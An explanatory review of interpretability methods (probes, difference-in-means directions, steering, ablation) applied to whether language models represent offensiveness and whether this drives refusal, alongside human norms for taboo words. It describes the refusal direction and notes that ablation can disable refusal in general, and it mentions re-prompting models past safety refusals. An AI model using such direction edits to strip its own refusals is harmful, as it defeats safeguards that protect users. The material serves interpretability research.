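# Do language models represent offensiveness internally, and does that representation cause refusal?

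## The question, and how a concept is looked for inside a model

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. They often refuse prompts that contain offensive words or ask for something harmful. People can rate how offensive a word is, and researchers average these scores into norm ratings. To look for offensiveness inside a model, researchers can examine the numbers it computes while producing a reply. They use methods from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to check whether some of these numbers track offensiveness, whether they rise and fall with human ratings, and whether changing them changes what the model refuses.

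The prompt "Why the fuck won't my bread rise?" contains a swear word but asks for nothing harmful. "Could you kindly explain how I might take out a loan in my neighbour's name without her noticing?" asks for help with fraud without using any rude words. A sensible assistant would answer the first and refuse the second, while a filter based only on vocabulary would do the opposite.

Offensiveness is distinct from several related properties. It is how far a word or text insults or upsets people, as people rate it. Tabooness is how socially unacceptable a word is to say. The swear word in the bread question is taboo, but it insults nobody. Toxicity means rude, hateful or abusive text, but in practice the term usually refers to an automatic classifier's score, which might well be higher for the baker's message than for the borrower's. Harmfulness is how far fulfilling a request would cause harm,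 whatever words it uses. Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude a text expresses. The baker sounds annoyed, while the borrower sounds charming. Refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked, and it is called over-refusal when the request was harmless.

In ordinary text, these properties mostly occur together. Slurs appear in hateful passages, and hateful passages are negative in tone. An experimenter who seems to have found a representation of offensiveness in a model may therefore have found a representation of any of the others instead.

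### What there is to look at

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and updates that list in a series of layers. Most of the models whose internals researchers study have a few dozen layers. In the standard description, given in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), each layer has an attention component that brings in information from earlier tokens and a second component, the MLP, that processes the result. Both add their output to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and they call its value for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

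Developers make a chat model by fine-tuning a model that continues text, using dialogue and examples or preferences about good replies. They also wrap each user message in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Researchers often take measurements at these markers because the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. Refusal comes largely from fine-tuning, but a model could learn which words offend earlier, from ordinary text. It might therefore represent offensiveness very well without that representation playing any part in refusal.

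A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects its popularity to a 2013 finding that, in some early models, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for current models, but grants that directions approximate many concepts well enough to be useful.

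The weak version, by contrast, can't be refuted, because any failure can be attributed to a feature it never covered. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The choice of feature can greatly change the result. In a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello, simple classifiers could tell black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Similarly, "toxic", "taboo" and "insulting to the person addressed" could give quite different results on the same activations.

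### A direction worked out by hand

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Collect activations *x* for texts that have some property and for matching texts that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

*r* = mean(*x* with the property) − mean(*x* without it)

Write *r̂* for the same arrow shrunk to length 1. The reading of any activation along the direction is then the dot product *r̂*·*x*, which is how far the activation lies along the arrow. Steering adds a multiple *α* of the direction while the model runs, and ablation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

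steering: *x′* = *x* + *αr*

ablation: *x′* = *x* − (*r̂*·*x*)*r̂*

Suppose each activation in a toy model is a pair of numbers, and the property is sentiment. The positive words are "superb" at (4, 3) and "pleasant" at (2, 1), with mean (3, 2). The negative words are "dull" at (0, −1) and "dreadful" at (−2, −1), with mean (−1, −1). Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives *r* = (4, 3), and dividing *r* by its length, 5, gives *r̂* = (0.8, 0.6).

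| Word | Activation | Reading along *r̂* | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (4, 3) | 5.0 | (0, 0) |
| pleasant | (2, 1) | 2.2 | (0.24, −0.32) |
| dull | (0, −1) | −0.6 | (0.48, −0.64) |
| dreadful | (−2, −1) | −2.2 | (−0.24, 0.32) |

After ablation, all four words have a reading of exactly zero along the direction, though they still differ in other ways. Steering can be shown with a neutral word, "spoon", which is at (1, 0) and has a reading of 0.8. Adding half of *r* moves it to (3, 1.5), with a reading of 3.3. Adding all of *r* moves it to (5, 3), with a reading of 5.8, which is higher than that of "superb". In a real model, the experimenter would then run the remaining layers and check whether the text had turned cheerful. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this with real activations in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, and Arditi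 and colleagues used the same arithmetic to find a direction that controls refusal.

Another common way to get a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations *x*. A linear probe learns weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*x* + *b* is close to the label or rating, and *w* serves as the direction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers mostly used it to study grammar and sentence length.

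A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions from a set of thousands. These directions are called features, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. The best-known feature, found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it pushed the model's replies towards the bridge. Features are convenient to work with, but *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that they do not consistently beat simple linear methods at predicting properties.

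### Three things "represents offensiveness" can mean

The weakest claim is that offensiveness is readable, meaning that it can be predicted from a model's activations. A stronger claim is that the representation is human-like, in that it ranks words, including moderately offensive ones, much as people do in norm ratings. The strongest claim is that the representation is causal, and specifically that it mediates refusal: an offensive word changes the representation, and that change affects what the model refuses. People regularly use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. Lee and colleagues make a related complaint that the literature on linear representations conflates whether a feature forms inside a model with whether the model uses it.

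### Readable

Readability is tested by a probe's accuracy on words or prompts left out of its training. They must be left out because a linear probe on an activation of 3,000 numbers has 3,000 weights, which is normally enough to fit any ratings of 500 words, even shuffled ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) turned this into a check, in which the experimenter gives each word type a random label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. The model cannot have learned the random labels, so any success in predicting them comes from the probe itself, and a probe for a real property should be much more accurate. The concern applies directly to swear words, because there are few of them and, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, a probe can score well by memorising which word is which.

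A less obvious problem is that a direction can depend on how the prompts are worded. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built difference-in-means directions for whether a prompt looks like a test of the model, using 36 combinations of phrasings around identical task text in ten models. Two directions from the same phrasing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two directions from different phrasings had a similarity of only 0.37. Directions that Noël constructed to carry no information about testing also recovered a good part of the published scores, because surface features of the text already separated the two groups of prompts. Noël says that researchers build refusal and truthfulness directions the same way, and there is no obvious reason why offensiveness directions would be exempt.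 A result from one prompt template therefore deserves little trust until someone has repeated it with other templates.

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the model does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed this with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained a probe, removed the direction it had found, and repeated this on what was left until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how accurately BERT still predicted words. Probes could tell where a phrase began with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%, slightly higher than before. Removing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), which probes could also detect easily, cut it from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random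 directions cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the model depended on the property.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in vision models that count objects, where some middle-layer activations influenced the answer even though probes could barely extract the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property.

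### Human-like

The natural test here is to correlate a model's readings with people's average ratings across many words. This test is often easy to pass, even for a signal that doesn't capture degrees of offensiveness. For example, if people rate four words 1, 2, 6 and 7 for offensiveness, an on/off signal that is 0 for the two mild words and 1 for the two strong ones has a correlation of 0.98 with the ratings.

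Difference in means is especially prone to this because it only has to separate two groups that the experimenter supplies. We can't predict from that where the words in between will fall. Tigges and colleagues found a wide stretch of neutral words in the middle of their sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, whereas on a properly graded scale positive sentiment would have shaded gradually into negative.

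A better test uses only offensive words that were not in the probe's training data, and measures how well the probe's readings correlate with people's ratings of offensiveness. It should also check how well the readings predict related properties, such as tabooness and unpleasantness. If they predict either one better than they predict offensiveness, the direction is probably mislabelled. These tests don't show whether the direction affects behaviour, because a model could rank insults exactly as people do and still refuse requests for entirely different reasons.

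### Causal

To show that a representation mediates refusal, an experimenter has to change the representation and measure how refusals change. Suppose a model refuses 2 of 100 harmless requests, and 12 of the same 100 when a swear word is added to each. The experimenter then ablates the offensiveness direction. If the model still refuses 2 of the original requests but only 3 of those with a swear word, the direction mediated most of the ten-point increase. If both counts drop to 0, the ablation may have disabled refusal in general, and the experimenter has learned little about why the swear word mattered.

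Steering alone cannot show that a model's representation of offensiveness causes its refusals in normal use. If adding a direction makes a model refuse, then the direction can produce refusals, but swear words might ordinarily cause them through a different mechanism. A small angle between an offensiveness direction and the refusal direction is even weaker evidence of a causal link. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested whether a direction's similarity to the refusal direction predicts how much steering with it changes refusal. They found no positive correlation for 67 behaviours in three models.

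Another difficulty is that some parts of a direction may affect the model's output much more than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid answers throughout, so a general breakdown does not explain the flips.

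Steering can also move an activation somewhere no real word puts it, as in the toy model, where "spoon" ended up with a more positive reading than "superb". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A toy network sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units adds the first two numbers of an activation, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is zero on every natural input. One of the B inputs is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding them gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), so the unit outputs 0.5 and the network classifies the input as A. An experimenter would count this predicted change as a success, although it came entirely from a unit that is never active when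 the network recognises a natural A input. The paper also found that common interventions on real models move activations away from their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but there is no general way yet to tell when. Keeping doses small and within the range of natural readings lowers the risk.

Side effects are a more common concern. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour significantly changed between 33 and 50% of the other behaviours they tested. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering methods and baselines and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. If steering towards offensiveness makes a model refuse more, it may also have made the model terser or less coherent, and an automatic scorer can misclassify a garbled reply as a refusal. Measuring fluency and ordinary task performance alongside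 refusal is the obvious way to check for this.

Ablation can remove more than its target. In the toy model, suppose the second number also tracked how formal a word is. Removing sentiment from "pleasant" moved that number from 1 to −0.32, so the word would have lost formality as well. To erase grammatical relations from BERT, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of its 768 dimensions, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so nearly all of the damage would have occurred without targeting grammatical relations. When they restored the erased labels and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the procedure had destroyed other information too.

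Ablation can also remove too little, or appear to. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect and partly compensated for the loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of this compensation comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one and stop when its signal is gone. On either account, a small change after ablation may understate what the component does in the intact model.

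Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure the two failures on one scale in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* An intervention is complete if it fully changes the targeted property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. In BERT, every method they tried showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. Methods that swapped a property's value, for instance from singular to plural, were far more reliable than methods that erased the property. This suggests replacing a swear word's value along the offensiveness direction with that of a mild counterpart, which would probably disturb the model less than removing the direction.

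Random directions are the standard control for both steering and ablation, and they must be the same size as the direction being tested. In the toy model, the arrow (−3, 4) has length 5, like *r*, but adding it to "spoon" leaves the sentiment reading at 0.8. If it changed the output as much as *r* did, the change would have nothing to do with sentiment. A single random direction is not quite enough, though. In an experiment on narrative text, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that one random direction moved the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at the higher strengths. The direction under study moved it much further, so the finding held, but a weaker effect would have been hard to distinguish from the effect of a random direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions, each matched in length to the real one, which gives at least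 some idea of how much their effects vary.

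## How people rate offensive words, and how far models share the ratings

Testing whether a model's readings are human-like requires human ratings to compare them with. Psychologists have collected word ratings for decades, mostly for ordinary vocabulary. Studies that cover swear words and slurs show that people judge "bad" words on more than one scale, and that a word's rating on each scale depends on who is judging.

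### Two ways to collect ratings

The traditional way to measure a word's offensiveness is to have people rate it on a scale. For example, Roest, Visser and Zeelenberg (2017), in *Dutch taboo norms*, had 87 psychology students in Rotterdam rate 672 Dutch words, 202 of them taboo, from 1 to 7. Each student rated how taboo every word is in general, how taboo it is to them personally, and how insulting it is. Half of them also rated valence (how pleasant the word is), and the others rated arousal (how exciting or calm it is). The average ratings were very stable. When the researchers split the students in half, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.98 or higher for both kinds of tabooness and for insult.

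Two people who find a word equally offensive may give it different ratings, and someone who has just read fifty vicious insults may find the next one mild. The Dutch students gave lower arousal ratings than people had given the same words in an earlier study with fewer taboo words. Janschewitz (2008), who compiled tabooness ratings for English words, had found a similar drop. Roest and colleagues suspect that long lists of taboo words make each one less exciting.

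Best-worst scaling gets around part of this by asking for comparisons. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used it to score 6,000 Reddit comments. Annotators saw four comments at a time and picked the most and the least offensive. If they pick A as the most offensive and D as the least, then A is more offensive than B, C and D, and B and C are both more offensive than D, so two choices settle five of the six possible pairs. Each comment appeared in eight sets, and six people judged each set, which gives 48 judgements per comment. The score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the share of judgements that picked the comment as most offensive minus the share that picked it as least offensive. A comment picked as most offensive 24 times and least offensive 6 times would score 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

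When Hada and colleagues split the annotations in half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. The scores formed a bell curve, with most comments in the middle, so people seem to perceive degrees of offensiveness. The researchers had deliberately picked extra comments with negative or exciting words, which will have affected the curve's shape. Comments could score high without swear words. One that called torture awesome and proposed murdering the families of terrorists scored 0.5.

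The weakness of best-worst scaling is that a word's score depends on the other words in the list. If the list contained only slurs, raters would always choose the mildest one as the least offensive, and it would get the lowest score, as "teapot" would in a normal list. Researchers therefore have to include ordinary words.

### Taboo words from 17 countries

Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Taboo language across the globe*, did this with 18 labs in 17 countries and 13 languages, from Finnish to Setswana. First, 1,046 native speakers wrote down every taboo word they could think of. Each lab then kept the words that at least 3% of its participants had listed, up to 252, and added about half as many ordinary words.

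The labs then collected ratings of six properties, with 455 raters for each. The properties were valence, arousal, concreteness (how far people can perceive the thing with their senses), age of acquisition (when people learn the word), tabooness, and offensiveness (how offensive the rater personally found the word). Raters saw six words at a time and picked the highest and the lowest, which shows which word ranks higher in 9 of the 15 possible pairs. Every word appeared in 30 different sets, and software turned the choices into scores from 0 to 1. In most samples, the scores from two random halves of the raters correlated above 0.80 for tabooness and offensiveness. Ratings of arousal and concreteness were less reliable.

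In most samples, the highest-scoring words were sexual words or slurs. Sexual words, often about the listener's mother, dominated the East Asian, Slavic and Spanish-speaking lists. Slurs were especially prominent in English-speaking and Central European countries. Italy was the only country with blasphemy among its twenty worst words.

Sulpizio and colleagues next used a regression to find which properties predict tabooness and offensiveness across all the words, including the ordinary ones. The regression gives each property a weight, which is the change in the predicted score when that property rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

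| Property | Weight for tabooness | Weight for offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.52 | −0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Concreteness | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Age of acquisition | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Written frequency (log scale) | −0.009 | −0.012 |

The first four properties run from 0 to 1, so their weights are comparable. Frequency has a different scale, which is why its weights look tiny. Unpleasantness matters more for offensiveness, and arousal matters more for tabooness. If two words differ only in valence, with one at 0.1 and the other at 0.7, the regression predicts that the less pleasant word will be 0.31 higher in tabooness and 0.43 higher in offensiveness. The pattern also held in an analysis of taboo words alone, so it doesn't just reflect the difference between taboo words and ordinary vocabulary.

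The Dutch ratings, collected with a different method, show a similar pattern. Arousal accounted for 71% of the variance in tabooness but only 45% of the variance in how insulting words were, while valence accounted for 51% and 56%, respectively. A direction inside a model that tracks arousal might therefore be mistaken for a tabooness direction, and one that tracks valence for an offensiveness direction.

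The more taboo or offensive a word was, the more people listed it in the first step, but the less often it appeared in written text. Nearly everyone knows these words and avoids them in public. A language model trained on public text therefore gets fewer examples of the strongest words than people's familiarity with them would suggest.

### Taboo but not offensive

Among taboo words, offensiveness and tabooness had an average correlation of 0.71, so each accounts for about half of the variance in the other. The gaps were widest for words like "sex" and "vagina", which people avoid in some settings but hardly anyone finds offensive. The Dutch students likewise rated the words for "erection", "orgasm" and "sperm" as taboo but not very insulting. Nineteen words with a general tabooness of at least 2 out of 7 were on the pleasant side of the valence scale, while no word that scored at least 2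 for insult was.

Tabooness and offensiveness also depend on the rater in different ways. Religious and nonreligious students in Rotterdam gave taboo words nearly the same average rating for general tabooness (3.69 and 3.57), but religious students rated them much higher for personal tabooness (3.41, against 2.68). Even people who aren't bothered by a word usually know that they aren't supposed to say it, so tabooness is partly knowledge of a social rule, which a model could plausibly learn from text. Offensiveness, as Sulpizio and colleagues measured it, is a personal reaction, and its average depends more on who took part. The Dutch insult scale measures a third property, how insulting a word is, so an experimenter has to check what the raters were asked before comparing their ratings with a model's activations.

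Janschewitz proposed that a word is taboo when it combines negative valence with high arousal. Reilly and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on 1,194 words, using tabooness ratings from 190 people and 23 possible predictors. According to *Perfecting the profane*, the Psychonomic Society's summary of the study, valence and arousal were the strongest predictors. Taboo words also tended to refer to body parts, bodily acts, gender or disease, and to contain abrupt consonants. The resulting statistical model accounted for only 43% of the variance in tabooness.

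Unpleasantness and arousal don't fully explain why a word is taboo. Reilly and colleagues point out that "cancer" is a very unpleasant and arousing word, but nobody in the United States disapproves of saying it. In the Netherlands, however, *kanker* is a swear word, and Roest and colleagues included it among their taboo words, along with compounds that join a disease to an insult. The disease is equally frightening in both countries, so the difference must come from convention.

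The findings on concreteness differ. Reilly and colleagues found taboo words to be more abstract, while in the 17-country regression concreteness has a small positive weight for tabooness when valence, arousal and the other predictors are held constant. The results may not conflict, given those controls and the different words used in the two studies. The effect is too small to be much use in identifying a direction.

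Emotion separates taboo words from ordinary ones fairly well. Sulpizio and colleagues classified 86% of words correctly using valence, arousal, concreteness, age of acquisition and frequency, compared with 66% for always guessing "taboo". When they predicted each sample from all the others, accuracy ranged from 75% for Setswana to 93% for British English. The errors come from words that are moderately to very arousing and mildly to moderately unpleasant. Taboo and ordinary words are both common in that range, and no threshold separates them.

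### Whose ratings, and from when

People in five of the countries in the study rated English words: Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States. For the words they shared, ratings from every pair of countries correlated above 0.70 for offensiveness and above 0.65 for tabooness. Despite these high correlations, the ratings of some words differed between countries. "Dick" was rated about equally taboo in all five, but its offensiveness varied a lot. A slur for people with intellectual disabilities was rated more offensive but less taboo in the United States than in Canada or Australia.

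These national differences limit how well any model can score. If American and Australian ratings of a set of words correlate at 0.8, a model that reproduced the Australian ratings perfectly would correlate at only 0.8 with the American ones. A researcher who had only the American ratings might conclude that the model represented offensiveness imperfectly.

Ratings also change over time. *Slurs have replaced swearwords as Australia's strongest taboos* (Downes, 2025) describes a survey in which Joshua Wedlock and colleagues at Macquarie University asked 60 Australian-born students to rate 55 words. The students rated racist, sexist, homophobic and ableist slurs as more offensive and more taboo than traditional swear words, with racist slurs highest. Words such as "bugger" and "bloody", which broadcasters once censored, now offend few Australians. A single survey of 60 students can't show a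 change, but slurs were also prominent among the worst words in the Australian sample of the 17-country study. Language models learn from text written over many decades, so a model could accurately represent how offensive "bloody" was in 1960.

### What models answer when asked

The easiest way to find out what a model has learned about a word is to ask it for a rating. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked ten open-weight models to rate more than 100,000 words, using instructions adapted from the ten human studies behind 14 sets of norms. They collected about 75 million ratings. Averaged over the 14 sets, the correlation with human norms ranged from 0.48 for the weakest model to 0.67 for the strongest.

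Kriegmair and Wulff also measured how much of the variation in ratings came from models disagreeing about individual words, after accounting for the models' consensus and each model's general tendency to rate high or low. This share was 4.8% for valence and 22.6% for arousal, so models seem to agree much more about how pleasant a word is than about how exciting it is.

The overall correlations probably understate how well models do on emotional properties, because five of the 14 sets concern the senses, such as how far people experience something by taste, and models tend to be bad at these. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) found that eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, matched people considerably less well on sensory ratings than on valence, arousal and concreteness. Gemma-2-9B, one of the smaller models, rated "lemon" 0.01 out of 5 for taste,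 while people rated it 4.45.

Their method is worth copying for offensive words. They averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than taking the single number it answered with. If a model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the word's score is 7.1. This picks up small differences between words that would all get the answer "7". They also recommend reporting both Pearson's correlation, which extreme words affect strongly, and Spearman's, which uses only the ranking. The two differed for taste and smell, where most words have ratings near zero. Offensiveness ratings are similarly skewed in ordinary vocabulary, so a high Pearson correlation might show only that the model can tell a few dozen slurs from thousands of harmless words.

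A model's ratings may match people's because the model saw the published human ratings during training. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, where they found a correlation of 0.8 between models' and people's ratings of word familiarity, and 0.9 after fine-tuning models on the task. The developers of most models don't release the training data needed to check this.

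None of these three studies collected ratings of offensiveness or tabooness. The closest property in Kriegmair and Wulff's set is morality, for which models and people rated how strongly they relate a word to morality or rules. An inoffensive word such as "justice" should score high on that. There appears to be no published study that compares models' offensiveness or tabooness ratings of single words with human norms.

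Models sometimes refuse to rate a word on safety grounds. When this happened, Kriegmair and Wulff asked again with a prompt that stressed the scientific context, and few ratings were missing in the end. These gaps hardly matter for ordinary vocabulary, but in a study of offensive words the refusals would presumably cluster among the most offensive ones. Dropping those words would remove the most informative data, and asking again would mean rating them with a different prompt from the rest.

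*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) compared models' offensiveness labels for whole texts with people's on five datasets and found correlations between 0.47 and 0.85, depending on the model and the dataset. On three of the datasets, models agreed with the human annotators better than a typical annotator agreed with the others. But a text contains many clues besides its worst word, including the topic and who the writer is attacking, so this agreement is only indirect evidence about how models rate single words.

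A model can also react to offensive wording when it isn't asked to rate it. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions and told GPT-4o-mini only to paraphrase them. Language experts then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four levels: polite, informal, derogatory and taboo. Taboo sentences dropped by 1.7 levels on average and derogatory ones by 0.87. Some of this would happen anyway, because a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But informal sentences dropped by only 0.38, so the model softened the stronger language more. GPT-4o-mini refused only 232 of about 70,000 requests.

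The study's scale is debatable because it ranks obscenity ("taboo") above slurs and name-calling ("derogatory"), while the Australian students would put slurs at the top. The result still shows that a model can respond strongly to offensive wording and almost never refuse. If the model has an internal signal for such wording, that signal could affect which words it chooses far more than whether it helps.

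### What probes find in the activations

The ratings a model gives on request don't show how it represents words internally. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes to predict 58 properties of 9,966 English words from the activations of ten models. Five were chat-era generative models, such as Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, and five were smaller BERT-type models. Most of the properties came from human ratings or experiments on how quickly and accurately people recognise words. Word frequency and a few others came from collections of text.

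An activation depends on the text around the word, so the researchers obtained each word's activation in three ways. They gave the model the word alone, put it in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or averaged its activations over 50 real sentences. At every layer they then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on words it had not seen. The measure of success was *R*², the share of variance in the ratings that the probe predicts. They repeated everything with the ratings shuffled between words and subtracted the result:

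selectivity = *R*² (real ratings) − *R*² (shuffled ratings)

This is the same idea as the random-label control for probes. However, *R*² on unseen words is negative when a probe does worse than always guessing the average, and the shuffled probes scored as low as −0.58. A probe that predicted only 10% of the variance could therefore have a selectivity of 0.68, so selectivity should be read alongside the ordinary *R*², which the paper also gives.

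Putting a word in context improved the probes' selectivity for every property, by a median of 0.11. Averaging over 50 sentences worked best, though the single question came close. The last layer was never the best place to read a property, and in the text-generating models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the final fifth of the network. Frequency was easiest to read in early layers, and valence, concreteness and social properties in later ones. This order was roughly the same in all ten models. Someone looking for offensiveness should therefore put the words in sentences and start with the middle layers, since failing to find it in the last layer would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

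The 58 properties did not include tabooness or offensiveness. They included two sets of ratings each for valence, arousal and dominance (how far a word suggests control or power), and one for socialness (how relevant a word's meaning is to social life). Socialness can't substitute for offensiveness, because a word like "wedding" is highly social but not offensive. No other published study appears to fit a model's activations directly to people's ratings of how offensive or taboo words are. It is therefore still unknown whether models have a graded, human-like representation of offensive words, although the human data and methods needed to find out already exist.

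### Why valence and arousal are imperfect stand-ins

Without such a study, the nearest evidence comes from valence and arousal, which researchers have located inside several models. These are sensible substitutes because they are the best known predictors of both tabooness and offensiveness, but they would misplace some words. A valence direction would score "orgasm" as harmless, although it is taboo. Valence and arousal together would score "murder" and "war" much like insults. In the Dutch norms, negative high-arousal words had slightly lower valence than taboo words, yet their average insult rating was 1.77, compared with 3.13 for taboo words.

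Standard word norms also contain few taboo words. Sulpizio and colleagues found that taboo words are almost the only words at the very bottom of the valence scale and the very top of the arousal scale. A probe trained on ordinary vocabulary therefore has to extrapolate to taboo words, and the linear relationship it learned may not hold for them. Arousal ratings are also less consistent between human studies than valence ratings. The Dutch ratings correlated with earlier ones at 0.98 for valence but only 0.77 for arousal.

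A direct test could use the data from the 17-country study, which has valence, arousal, tabooness and offensiveness scores for the same words. After training a probe on offensiveness, an experimenter would check whether its readings on new words still predict offensiveness once unpleasantness is held constant. The partial correlation measures this. Write *r*(po) for the correlation between probe readings and offensiveness, *r*(pu) for the one between probe readings and unpleasantness, and *r*(ou) for the one between offensiveness and unpleasantness:

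partial correlation = [*r*(po) − *r*(pu) × *r*(ou)] / √[(1 − *r*(pu)²) × (1 − *r*(ou)²)]

Suppose the probe's readings correlate at 0.60 with offensiveness and at 0.85 with unpleasantness, while offensiveness and unpleasantness correlate at 0.70. The numerator is then 0.60 − (0.85 × 0.70) = 0.005, and the partial correlation is about 0.01, so the probe would have found only unpleasantness.

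## Sentiment as a direction inside language models

A probe for offensiveness can measure only unpleasantness, so it helps to know how models represent the difference between positive and negative text. Tigges and colleagues did the best-known early study of this in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the larger of which has 2.8 billion parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, but the study is still a good example to follow because the researchers found a direction for sentiment, then swapped it and removed it and measured how the output changed.

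### Five routes to one direction

The researchers generated short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the expected next word is one like "terrible". They recorded the activations at the adjectives and derived a direction from them in five ways. Difference in means and logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, use labels that mark each adjective as positive or negative. The next two methods use no labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line along which they vary most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for the direction that changes the model's output most when the activations' components along it are swapped between a positive and a negative review.

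In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and at most 0.02 with a random direction, so they seem to approximate the same direction. The success of the unlabelled methods is less impressive because the adjectives were all strongly positive or strongly negative and differed in little else.

The directions also worked on ordinary web text. GPT-4 labelled the tokens with the most extreme readings, and its labels matched the direction for 78 to 89% of them, depending on the method. The direction evidently tracks what a sentence means as well as which words it contains. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" have negative readings in the first layers and positive ones a few layers later. Across 27 examples of negation, 78 to 100% of the readings changed sign by the tenth layer.

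### Swapping the direction

To test whether the direction affects the output, the researchers ran a model on two texts with opposite sentiment and gave one text the other's reading along the direction, leaving the rest of the activation alone:

*x′* = *x* + (*r̂*·*x*(other) − *r̂*·*x*)*r̂*

In the toy model from the start, "dull" is at (0, −1) with a reading of −0.6, and "superb" has a reading of 5.0. Giving "dull" the reading of "superb" means adding 5.6 times (0.8, 0.6), which moves it to (4.48, 2.36). This always produces a reading that some real text has, whereas steering with an arbitrary multiple may not.

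The researchers did this with template reviews and with 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews that people labelled. The table shows the share of Pythia-1.4B's answers that switched between positive and negative at each method's best layer.

| Method | Similarity to difference in means (GPT-2 small) | Template reviews switched | Real phrases switched |
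|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.00 | 82% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 86% | 17% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 73% | 12% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 73% | 15% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 100% | 54% |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0% | 1% |

Every method's direction did far better than a random one, so the direction does influence the answer. But DAS switched about three times as many real phrases as any other method, even though its direction was fairly similar to theirs, at least in GPT-2 small. Similar directions therefore don't always have similar effects. DAS has an advantage because it searches for a direction with a large effect on the output, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it might overfit or push activations outside their normal range.

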